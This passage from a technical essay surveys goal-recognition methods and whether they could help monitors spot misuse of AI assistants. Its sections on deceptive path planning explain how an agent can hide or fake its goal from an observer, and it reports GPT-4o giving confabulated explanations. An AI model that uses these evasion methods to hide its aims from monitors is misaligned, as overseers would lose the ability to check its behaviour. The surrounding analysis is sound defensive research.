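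Finding the lowest-cost plans took 20 to 35 minutes for each blocks problem on the computers of the time. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but when given 10% of the actions, it never ranked the true word first.

The test conditions favoured the method. In four of the six domains the hidden plans were perfectly efficient, so the people in those tests were as rational as the theory assumes. The true goal was always on the list, and every observation was correct. Still, the results show that a few actions can be enough to identify the goal when there are few possible goals and the costs are real.

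Masters and Sardina later showed that subtracting the lowest cost of any plan for the goal, as in the 2009 paper, gives the same answer in less than half the time. The exceptions are cases like goal M, where every lowest-cost plan contains the observations.

They also proved that an observer can rank a person's possible destinations from only where the person started and where they are now, without knowing the route between. Suppose that someone enters an airport, wanders off to buy a newspaper and a coffee, and may be heading for any of several gates. The cost of the walk so far is the same whichever gate the person wants, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With equal priors, the ranking depends only on how much closer each gate is now than it was at the entrance.

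If conversations worked like this, a monitor could discard the transcript and keep only a record of what the user now has, which is roughly a capability inventory. But a person in an airport has a single position that a camera can see, while the assistant can't see most of what a user already knows and owns.

### Counting landmarks

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi found a way to avoid most of the planning. A landmark is a step or fact that every plan for a goal must include, such as having the key to a locked room. The recognizer works out the landmarks of each candidate goal in advance and then counts how many the person has reached. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) gives the basic score, called goal completion, as

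$$h_{gc}(G) = \frac{\text{number of landmarks of } G \text{ achieved}}{\text{total number of landmarks of } G}$$

Many goals share landmarks, and a shared landmark does little to tell them apart. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) therefore describes a second score that weights each landmark by its uniqueness, which is one divided by the number of candidate goals that have it. A goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks.

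Geib and Goldman's intruder library shows the difference when theft and vandalism are the only candidate goals. Each goal has a single recipe, so every step in it is a landmark. *Recon*, *break-in* and *clean* belong to both goals, so each gets a weight of one half, while every other step gets a weight of one.

| Steps achieved | Theft, completion | Vandalism, completion | Theft, weighted | Vandalism, weighted |
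|---|---|---|---|---|
| *recon*, *break-in*, *clean* | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| The same three and *gain-root* | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

After *gain-root*, theft leads on both scores, more clearly on the weighted one. But vandalism leads in the top row only because its plan is shorter. After inferring the same three steps, Geib and Goldman's program rated the two goals equally likely. A landmark score measures how much of a plan is complete, not how likely it is that someone is following it. The score doesn't include the prior probability of each goal, so a trainee locksmith could score 90% for burglary.

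*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) reports that landmark scores recognize goals quickly and accurately, and can also shorten the list of candidates for a slower method. The second use seems better for misuse detection. Landmark counting doesn't need plan costs and works with steps in any order, so it suits requests better than the planner method. If a harmful project has a few essential steps, a monitor can count them with little computation, and a method that accounts for priors can then examine the cases with high scores.

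### Inverse planning as a theory of how people guess

Psychologists arrived at a similar method while studying how people understand each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) proposed that we guess other people's goals by inverse planning, which means working backwards from their behaviour using a rough model of how a sensible person would pursue a goal.

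Ramírez and Geffner score a whole sequence of actions at once. Inverse planning scores every action separately. For a person in situation $s$ with goal $g$, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s, a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s, a')}}$$

where $Q_g(s, a)$ is minus the expected cost of reaching $g$ if the person starts with $a$, and the sum runs over all the available actions. Researchers call someone who behaves like this Boltzmann-rational. Such a person usually takes the best action, sometimes takes a slightly worse one, and rarely takes a terrible one. If two actions lead to the goal at total costs of 5 and 7, the person picks the cheaper one 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 55% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. To infer the goal, the observer multiplies the prior of each goal by the probabilities of all the observed actions:

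$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The maze contained a wall, which was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

The gap changed how people interpreted the same path. When the wall was solid and the alien walked around it, viewers thought goals A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the alien still walked around, they thought B unlikely, because an alien going to B would have used the gap. So viewers considered what the alien could have done but didn't. If the alien then turned towards B, they switched to B almost at once.

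Baker and colleagues compared four explanations of these ratings: that viewers assume one fixed goal, that they allow the goal to change, that they allow for a subgoal on the way, or that they just look at the latest move. The explanation in which the goal can change fitted best, with a 25% chance of a change after each move.

At that rate, a goal has only a 6% chance of lasting ten moves, which is reasonable for aliens in a maze but far too low for a project that takes weeks. Any monitor that uses this kind of model needs a setting for the rate of goal change. A high rate means the monitor gives little weight to early requests that would explain later ones, while a low rate makes it slow to detect that a user has given up a goal.

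### People who plan badly

Boltzmann-rational people make random slips, but they always know the best route. Real people often plan a few steps ahead without knowing the best route, then find that they forgot something and go back for it.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this into the model of the person. Their simulated planner searches for a route only until it runs out of a randomly chosen search budget. It then follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The recognizer, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

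1. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. In the main tests there were ten for each goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, it extends only those plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation.
3. It raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation and lowers the weight of the others.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold nearly all the weight, it can drop the weakest and generate new ones, including goals that it had earlier dismissed.

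A goal's probability is the sum of the weights of its hypotheses. Because the simulated person plans only a little at a time, the recognizer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

The difference shows in a maze where coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works once. In one case the person picks up a key, heads off, and then turns back for another key that the blue gem requires. At that point SIPS switches its guess to the blue gem, while a Boltzmann-rational model continues to favour the yellow gem because it treats going back as a random slip. In another case the person wastes a key and can no longer reach the blue gem. Ramírez and Geffner's formula would give that goal a probability of zero, because no plan that includes the observed actions can achieve it. SIPS correctly infers that the person wanted the blue gem and failed.

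This matters for catching misuse because many people with bad intentions are also incompetent. If a burglar studies the wrong kind of lock, a recognizer that assumes perfect planning would count the mistake as evidence of innocence.

In a pilot study, eight people judged ten such paths. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann-rational model, even though the Boltzmann-rational model had the unfair advantage of seeing the paths in advance. In a larger comparison across four domains, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 67% to 91% of problems after seeing three quarters of the path. On a version of the network intrusion problem with 20 possible goals, it was right 65% of the time after a quarter of the path and 87% after half. SIPS took an average of 28 seconds per step on that problem. A Boltzmann-rational model that did not see the paths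 in advance took 18 minutes per step and did no better than guessing.

The paths in that comparison came either from perfect planners or from the same model of imperfect planning that SIPS assumes. A more informative test used paths from five real people, and SIPS got the goal right 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with a word-spelling task. That is a small sample, though, and the tasks had only three and five possible goals.

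### How words became evidence

All these methods infer goals from actions. To use them on requests, we need the probability that a person with a given goal would say a given sentence. Until recently, no program could estimate this for ordinary English. Language models can estimate it because they are trained to assign probabilities to text.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a human and a robot working together to get one of four gems. At the start, the human gives the robot an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" For each gem, the program works out the best joint plan and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking doors and handing over keys. It gives those actions to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, along with seven examples of how people put such actions into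 words. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the probability GPT-3 assigns to the human's actual sentence with the probabilities of the actions.

In the blue door example, the human can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer to a different door. Someone who wanted either of those gems would be unlikely to give this instruction, so the program favours the yellow and blue gems before anyone has moved.

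The researchers tested this on 20 scenarios and asked 120 people, half of whom didn't see the instructions, to guess the same goals. At the start, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it, the same as guessing at random among the four gems. People gave it 0.51 and 0.23. By the end, both the program and the people gave the true goal a probability above 0.9, with or without the instruction, because the actions had made the goal clear. An assistant that only talks can use the instruction to make a better early guess, but it never sees the actions that would confirm the goal.

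*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) measured how large that drawback is. Its system, CLIPS, is itself the assistant and has to act on instructions that may be vague. If the human asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, CLIPS works out which one would help.

| Evidence used | Gems: probability of the true goal | Household tasks: probability of the true goal |
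|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The 100 people who tried the gem problems averaged 0.67. Words helped more than actions in both settings, which is encouraging for inferring goals from a chat. Removing the actions still lowered the household result by about two fifths.

CLIPS also updates its estimate of the human's goal using only what the human says and does. A recognizer that takes part in the events it observes can go wrong if it counts its own behaviour as evidence. For example, an assistant that has done nothing so far may conclude that the human wants something that requires no help. Goldman and colleagues' space station model likewise did not count the system's help as evidence.

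A language model can also translate a description into a form that a planner can use. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, wrote 18 short stories about a game show. In one, Alice has a gold trophy two steps to the east, a silver one three steps to the south and a bronze one five steps to the south, and she walks four steps south. She has gone past the silver trophy, so she presumably wants the bronze. A language model turned each story into code describing the course, its rules and Alice's moves, and an inverse planner inferred her goal from that code. Its answers correlated at 0.93 with those of 46 people, against 0.66 for the spring 2023 version of GPT-4 when it answered directly. These puzzles are simple enough for people's answers to be a good standard, although agreeing with people is not the same as being right.

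### What a conversation doesn't supply

Every method here starts from a fixed list of goals. Ramírez and Geffner's domains had at most about 20 goals, and the mazes had three or four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note in their SIPS paper that the goals people pursue are "easily infinite". CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which becomes impossible when the list is long.

Leaving a goal off the list makes the others look too likely, as with the crime novelists in the burglary example. In the grid example, a list containing only A and C gave C a probability of 88%, even though the walker was going to E.

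These methods also need a model of what each action requires and what it changes. Such a model is easy to write for a maze, which has few rules, but nobody has written one that covers what a person can do after reading an explanation of how locks work. That depends on what they already knew, what tools they have and whether they understood the explanation. A language model might write the rules as it goes along, as with Alice and the trophies, but those stories included all the rules that mattered. In a real conversation, the program would have to supply most of the rules itself, and any errors in them would carry over into its suspicions about the user's plan.

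Costs are the most awkward requirement, because asking an assistant a question costs almost nothing. Suppose a homeowner can ask the burglar's four questions from the Bayes' rule example out of curiosity, at no cost. Protecting the house then costs the same with or without the questions, so $\Delta$ is zero and Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the questions a likelihood of one half. The likelihood under burglary can't be more than one, so all four questions together can at most double the odds of burglary. Someone who starts with a 1% probability of being a burglar stays below 2%, whereas the same questions raised that probability to 72% in the earlier calculation.

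The formula fails here because it compares asking these four questions with not asking them and treats the two as equally natural for a homeowner, who might have asked any of a million other things. The problem again comes from the approximation about plans of equal cost, this time with a million plans instead of four. Adding a small cost for each unnecessary question would loosen the limit, but the answer would then depend on how large a cost someone arbitrarily chose.

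The language model's probabilities don't have this defect, since they are spread over everything a person might say. They seem to be the part of this work that applies best to a chat. The part that applies least well is the assumption, built into Ying and Zhi-Xuan's programs, that people mention the steps that matter because they want help with them. This describes most users well enough, but someone who is hiding a goal has good reason to leave those steps out.

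## When the person observed hides or disguises the goal

Cost-based recognizers work because people usually pursue their goals efficiently. Someone willing to waste a little effort can mislead such a recognizer by heading for the wrong place before going to the right one. Geib and Goldman allowed for unseen steps, but that solves only part of the problem. In *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012) point out that earlier methods treated missing observations as accidents, whereas a hostile person chooses actions partly because they are hard to see.

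### Showing the false and hiding the real

In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina studied the problem from the deceiver's side. In their example the deceiver is a convoy taking an important person to one of five places, and the observer will send an assassin on learning which. (Researchers often call this "privacy protection", and the mathematics is the same whoever is hiding.)

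A deceiver can show the false, by making some other goal look more likely than the real one, or hide the real, by keeping the true goal from standing out from the others. Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if, at that point, the observer thinks some other goal is at least as likely as the real one. The *last deceptive point* is the last such step on the route. After that, the observer thinks the real goal is the most likely one until the person arrives.

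The deceiver wants this point to be as close to the destination as possible. Masters and Sardina measure the distance remaining from this point rather than counting deceptive steps, because someone circling a decoy can take many deceptive steps without getting closer to the destination.

For an observer who uses Ramírez and Geffner's method and starts with equal priors, three distances decide how near the deceiver can get. Let $a$ be the distance from the start to the real goal, $b$ the distance from the start to a decoy, and $c$ the distance between the two goals. Such an observer ranks goals by how much nearer each one is now than it was at the start. On the shortest route between the two goals, at a distance $r$ from the real one, the goals are therefore tied when

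$$r - a = (c - r) - b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{a + c - b}{2}$$

With several decoys, the smallest $r$ counts. Within that distance of the real goal, every step is truthful, whatever route the person took.

Suppose someone in a town with a square grid of streets is walking to a bank four blocks east and six blocks north of where they start. A library is eight blocks due north of the start. The bank is $a = 10$ blocks from the start, the library is $b = 8$ blocks from the start, and the two buildings are $c = 6$ blocks apart, so $r = 4$. One tipping point is the corner six blocks north of the start, which is four blocks from the bank and two from the library. The walker is now six blocks nearer to both buildings, so the observer thinks they are equally likely destinations. If the walker then goes one block east, the bank's probability rises to 88% (with $\beta = 1$).

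To show the false, the walker could go to the library first and then to the bank, which takes 14 blocks instead of 10. One block before the library, the observer gives the library a probability of 88%. A human observer would realise the library was not the goal when the walker passed it without going in. The formula uses only the walker's current position, so the library keeps the higher probability until the walker gets back to the tipping point.

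The walker could hide the real goal by going six blocks north and then four east. This route is 10 blocks, as short as any route to the bank, so hiding the goal in this town adds no distance.

The formula also shows when concealment is impossible. If the two goals are in opposite directions from the start, $r$ equals $a$, and the first step reveals the walker's goal. If the real goal is on the way to the decoy, $r$ is zero, and the observer can't tell which goal the walker has until they stop. The second case is more worrying for an assistant, because a trainee locksmith learns everything a burglar needs before moving on to the rest of the trade.

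Equal priors make the observer's job look easier than it is. If the bank starts with a probability of 1% and the library with 99%, the library remains the more probable goal until the walker is one block from the bank. The observer therefore takes longer to recognize a rare goal, even when the person does nothing to hide it.

Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems using maps from video games, with three extra candidate goals on each map. The shortest routes had an average length of 216. Going to a decoy first increased this to 375, or 74% more, while the shortest routes that stayed deceptive all the way to the radius averaged 249, only 15% more. Even the routes chosen only for being shortest were deceptive in 40% of cases when the walker was halfway to the radius, because routes to different places overlap. These results assume an observer who doesn't expect deception,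 which Masters and Sardina consider reasonable for a first encounter.

In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) extended these ideas from maps to planning problems in general. They object to counting ambiguity as deception, arguing that an observer who correctly believes the real goal is one of several hasn't been deceived. They call an action deceptive only if no optimal plan for the real goal could begin with it from the current position. By that definition, the route to the bank that adds no distance has no deceptive steps, and the only deceptive steps on the route through the library are the last two blocks north. They also measure what share of a plan is added for deception, which is 4 of the 14 blocks on the library route.

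An observer who is uncertain about the goal can ask a question or wait, but one who has been misled sees no reason to do either.

### Plans that stay ambiguous to the end

On a map, the observer eventually sees where the walker stops. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, do not assume that the observer can see the outcome. Their observer knows which actions are possible but receives only a signal from each one, and different actions can produce the same signal. The observer tracks every situation that fits the signals so far. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the real goal and the complete record of signals still fits at least $k$ candidate goals.

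One of their examples is a robot that assembles furniture. Suppose it can build a chair (seat, back and legs), a stool (seat and legs) or a table (top and legs), and the observer's sensor can't tell a seat from a table top. Building a stool is then 2-ambiguous, because the full record of observations fits a table equally well. Building a chair is not 2-ambiguous, because only a chair has a back.

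The same framework covers robots designed to make their goals clear to people. A *j-legible* plan leaves at most $j$ goals possible, and a cooperative robot can also make its purpose clear early by picking up the back of the chair first. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But this is the worst case, and a person who only hopes to go unnoticed doesn't need a plan that is guaranteed to hide the goal.

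### Lowering confidence when behaviour makes no sense

An observer who sees someone wandering should become less sure where they are going. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved that Ramírez and Geffner's formula can instead raise the probability of whichever goal was already most likely. This happens when a detour lengthens the route to every goal by the same amount.

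The shape of the formula causes this. If two goals have cost differences of 0 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the leading goal gets a probability of 81%. A pointless detour that raises the differences to 5 and 7 increases that probability to 88%.

Their replacement starts by measuring how sensible the behaviour looks under its most favourable interpretation:

$$RM = \max_{G} \frac{\text{lowest cost of reaching } G}{\text{lowest cost of reaching } G \text{ given the observed actions}}$$

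This is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal, and it falls as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. The new formula is

$$P(G \mid O) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta \Delta(G, O)}, \qquad \beta = RM^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly confidence drops. (Priors can multiply the result as usual.) In one test, a walker heads straight for one of three goals and then starts going round in circles. With $\gamma = 2$, the goal's probability is 98% at first, 58% after one loop and 34% after many, which is almost an even split.

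The new formula never changes the ranking of the goals, so it can't find a hidden one, but Masters and Sardina suggest using low confidence to flag possible deception. In the town, if someone visits the library and then goes one block past the tipping point, the formula gives the bank 74% instead of 88%. But the walker who goes north and then east has taken a shortest route, so $RM$ stays at 1 and there is no warning. The method is much better at noticing deception that makes the route much longer than deception that adds little or no distance.

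### Changing the map

Someone who controls the environment can also make goals easier to tell apart. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines *worst-case distinctiveness* as the largest number of steps a person can take along an optimal path before the path fits only one goal. In the paper's example, an airport has one entrance and two gates. Passengers can walk four steps before they have to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0. To protect passengers who have nothing to hide, the barrier must not lengthen the shortest route to either gate.

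In the town with the bank and the library, worst-case distinctiveness is 6. Closing the first six side streets east of the avenue that leads north reduces it to 0. Someone can still reach the bank in 10 blocks, but only by turning east at the start.

With this change, a walker can no longer hide their goal without taking a longer route, and deceiving the observer now takes at least two extra blocks. Unfortunately, going north now immediately convinces a naive observer that the walker is heading for the library, where previously the observer would have been undecided. Masters and Sardina noted more generally that redesigning an environment can make deception easier, because the person can start misleading the observer earlier.

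Keren and colleagues first assumed that people act efficiently and that the observer sees every step. Their *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015) extended the measure to people who are inefficient, whether on purpose or not. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers observers who miss some steps, and improves recognition by choosing where to put sensors. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) trains a model to predict worst-case distinctiveness for people who don't plan perfectly, and experiments with human subjects confirmed that the resulting environments made people's goals easier to recognize. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes how to change an environment to keep goals private instead.

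The closest thing an assistant has to a barrier is probably a clarifying question, though a false answer gets past it.

### Choosing where to look

All these observers watch passively. Lisý and colleagues model recognition as a game in which the observer also has to decide where to look. At each step the actor takes an action while the observer picks a sensor setting, and each setting detects some actions better than others. The actor wants a valuable plan that attracts little notice. If a plan is worth $g$ unseen and the observer correctly identifies $n$ of its actions, the actor receives

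$$u = \frac{g}{1 + n}$$

and the observer loses the same amount. A plan worth 90 is therefore worth only 30 once the observer has identified two of its actions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. It usually involves randomness. An actor with two equally good plans should choose between them at random, and an observer who always watched the same place would be easy to avoid.

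A small example shows how much the actor's reasoning can matter. An actor has plans A, B and C, with expected values of 9, 9 and 7. With equal priors, the observations alone give the plans probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Recognizer | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the observations | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C |
| Multiplies each probability by the plan's value to the actor | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | C |
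| Assumes a strictly rational actor | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | B |

The third recognizer rules out C because a rational actor would never accept 7 when 9 is available. A and B are equally attractive, so the recognizer uses the observations to choose between them.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from a two-point difference, and it depends on the observer knowing what the actor values. If the observer thinks more than about 23% of actors would choose C anyway, by mistake or for their own reasons, C becomes the best answer again. Lisý and colleagues accept that real agents are unlikely to be perfectly rational and suggest relaxing the assumption that they are.

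They tested the method on a simplified computer network with 12 possible attacks, which an intruder could combine into more than 150,000 plans. They ran each of five plans 200 times. The program ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs and gave it a median rank of fifth. That is impressive with so many candidates, but an operator who acted on the top answer would be wrong more often than not. The program did worst on the plan that a rational attacker was least likely to choose.

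Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, solved a related game with two possible targets. The attacker walks towards one of them, and at every step the defender must commit resources to one target without being able to move them later. In equilibrium, the defender commits resources to the target it initially considers more likely whenever the attacker makes new progress towards it, and to the other target whenever the attacker doesn't. Because of this hedging, an attacker who wants the likelier target gains nothing by wandering.

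In one test the priors were 60% and 40%, and the likelier target was 15 steps away. The hedging defender placed an expected 15 units there, whatever the attacker did, while a defender who simply protected the target with the higher cost-based probability placed 8.3. At the less likely target, the hedger placed only 6 units and the other defender placed 15. Weighted by the priors, the hedger's average was slightly higher, at 11.4 units to 11.

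The guarantee is less reassuring for misuse because it applies to the goal with the higher prior probability, and a harmful goal almost always has the lower one. The game also weights losses at the two targets equally, whereas a company watching for misuse would care much more about one kind of mistake than the other.

### Observers that learn

A trick that works once may fail when repeated against an observer that learns from each attempt. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated agent cross a grid 400 times towards one of five goals. The observer was a neural network that predicted the destination from roughly the first half of each route. After every trip, it was updated using the complete route and the true goal.

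Existing deceptive methods started well but got steadily worse, because they kept producing similar routes and the observer learned to recognize them. A method that changed its routes to anticipate what the observer would learn kept the probability the observer assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. When Cao and colleagues added pirates who used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught the adaptive one least.

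Learning therefore helps the observer, but an opponent who also learns can undo much of the gain. Both sides received generous feedback in the experiment, since the observer was told the agent's true goal after each trip and the agent was told what the observer had guessed. A company running an assistant rarely finds out what a user did with the answers, so it lacks the labels that made this observer improve.

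### Suspicion depends on who is watching

An observer who can't identify a goal may still find the behaviour suspicious. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, who include Kaminka, argue that suspicion is in the mind of the observer. The same actions can look innocent to one person and alarming to another, depending on what each expects and how much risk each will tolerate. They define three kinds of behaviour that should arouse it when one of the possible goals is dangerous:

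- Obfuscation keeps a dangerous goal about as likely as some other goal.
- Loitering is aimless activity near a dangerous goal, where "near" means at about the radius from *Deceptive Path-Planning*.
- Deception keeps some other goal at least as likely as the real one, in this case by means of repeated detours.

Thirty people watched short videos of robots in a warehouse, robots in a hospital, and trucks and planes delivering chemicals. They could press a button marked "Suspicious" and could then stop the agent.

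| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Average steps before the flag | Average distance from danger when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Disguising the goal hardly affected whether people became suspicious, but deceptive and obfuscating agents got closer to the danger before people suspected them. Some of the extra steps were due to detours, which make a plan longer. Loitering kept people in doubt longest. They watched for about eight more actions before stopping the agent, compared with two to four for the other dangerous behaviours.

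The 23% is the most troubling figure, because those agents were going directly to a safe place. Viewers had reason to be wary, since the instructions had warned them that some agents might be malicious and four out of five videos showed an agent heading for danger. Viewers were also much more likely to flag safe behaviour in the chemical deliveries than in the other two settings. In early trials, people often said the agents' actions in that setting were hard to interpret, which suggests that some of the suspicion came from confusion.

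### From maps to conversations

Most of the observer's defences depend on deception taking substantial effort. Rostobaya and colleagues note that a moving agent spends time and energy to deceive, while someone can send false signals over a computer network with little effort. A conversation is much more like the network, because a user can give a false reason in one sentence and change the subject with no extra effort. Honest users also change the subject often, so a measure of wasted effort would flag curious people at least as often as dishonest ones.

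A user who gives a false purpose may get an answer to the wrong problem, because the assistant fits its answer to the stated purpose. Users also have to get any information they need from the assistant at some point, whatever else they talk about. Unrelated requests can change an estimate of what a user wants, but they can't remove anything from a list of what the user has already received. A capability inventory is therefore probably harder to distort than a guess about goals, at least for the parts of a project that pass through the assistant.

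The larger difference is that an observer with a fully visible map always sees the deception end, because the walker arrives somewhere. A conversation has no such arrival, and some of the steps may take place outside it, including through another account. The last deceptive point can fall after the last message, and then no method of analyzing the conversation will reach it. Kulkarni and colleagues' observer, who is left with a finished record that fits several goals, is a better model of the assistant's position than an observer with a map.

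Masters and Sardina cite the game theorist João Hespanha's argument that an observer who doesn't know what to believe has to decide as if it had made no observations. For an assistant, that means going back to the prior, under which almost every user is harmless.

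## How well language models infer goals from partial evidence

Most of the methods so far need someone to write down what each action requires and changes. Language models don't need this, because they have already learned a lot about what people do and why, and they can process requests in ordinary English. It is less clear whether they can keep combining evidence as it arrives, which is necessary to recognize a plan spread over many requests.

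### Choosing from a list of goals

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the kind of problem that planning researchers use. Each prompt contained the rules of the domain, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a hidden plan. The model had to score every goal so that the scores added up to one, name the top-scoring goal, or goals if there was a tie, and then explain its answer. It got no examples or training for the task.

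The problems came from four domains: stacking lettered blocks (about 20 candidate goals), following a student around a campus (two goals), delivering packages by truck (seven goals) and moving cargo with dockyard robots (seven goals, with plans of about 52 actions). The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, both now superseded, and two small models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. Gusmão and colleagues compared these models with landmark counting, which scores a goal by the share of its necessary steps that the observer has seen.

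| Actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

The top row overstates how well the language models did. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first, so a model could raise its accuracy by naming more goals. Precision, which here means the chance that a goal picked at random from those named is the true one, corrects for this.

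| Recognizer | Goals named at 10% | Precision at 10% | Goals named at 100% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 | 39% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS | 4.9 | 28% | 1.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 15% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16% | 1.8 | 32% |

In the blocks task, GPT-OSS named an average of 6.6 of about 20 possible goals after seeing a tenth of the actions. Its picks included the right goal 63% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the same number of random picks. Landmark counting named an average of 1.3 goals and included the right one 44% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks. So GPT-OSS inferred something from the actions, but much less than its 67% suggests.

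The same effect explains why GPT-5.4 was less accurate when it was given 30% of the actions instead of 10%. It shortened its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the correct one.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small free model, beat GPT-5.4 at every level of evidence, probably because it reasoned more. GPT-OSS wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, which leaves little room for reasoning beyond the answer itself. I would not conclude that GPT-5.4 can't do the task.

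[Correction to the last sentence above: it should read "The result therefore says little about what GPT-5.4 could do with more reasoning."]

### Explanations that don't match the answers

Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations for the block problems. The models wrote these explanations after giving their scores, so an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

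GPT-4o often confabulated, giving plausible reasons that contradicted the facts or its own scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. It was also overconfident, picking a single goal after seeing only a few actions, even though several goals fitted them equally well. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing actions but also tended to commit early. Once it correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, and then chose a wrong one. Another time it saw every action and still worked out the wrong final tower.

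GPT-OSS mostly tracked where the blocks were after the observed moves and looked for goals that matched. This worked well with full evidence, but with partial evidence it sometimes mistook a half-built tower for a finished one. The prompt didn't mention that the record could have gaps. Qwen failed more crudely, often returning nothing or a fragment such as "You put x on table."

All four models also showed position bias. They gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. A monitor that prompts a model to choose between possible explanations should therefore shuffle them and run the prompt more than once.

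### Priors instead of evidence

GPT-4o inferred the correct goal 44% of the time with a tenth of the evidence and 45% with all of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it was relying on priors, meaning general knowledge about which goals are likely, and was not integrating the evidence. In Bayes' rule, this means the model's estimate stays close to $P(G)$ whatever $O$ contains. In the burglary example, it would keep the probability of burglary near 1% after four requests that should raise it to 72%. A model with the opposite prior, which treats any question about locks as sinister, would likewise fail to adjust to evidence of innocence.

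The flat accuracy makes the problem look worse than it was, though. GPT-4o named fewer than half as many goals at the end as at the start, and its precision doubled. It must have used some of the evidence to keep its accuracy steady with a shorter list. Its real failure was on the dockyard problems, where it was given the whole plan, named an average of 1.9 of the seven possible goals, and was right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. General knowledge seems unlikely to favour one arrangement of cargo over another, so the model probably lost track of a long plan. On the campus problems, where plans were about five actions long, its list always included the right goal.

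### One task revealed in pieces

Real requests come in separate messages, with the model's own replies in between. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting tasks that models could already do across several messages. One was a school maths problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then gives one more fact per message.

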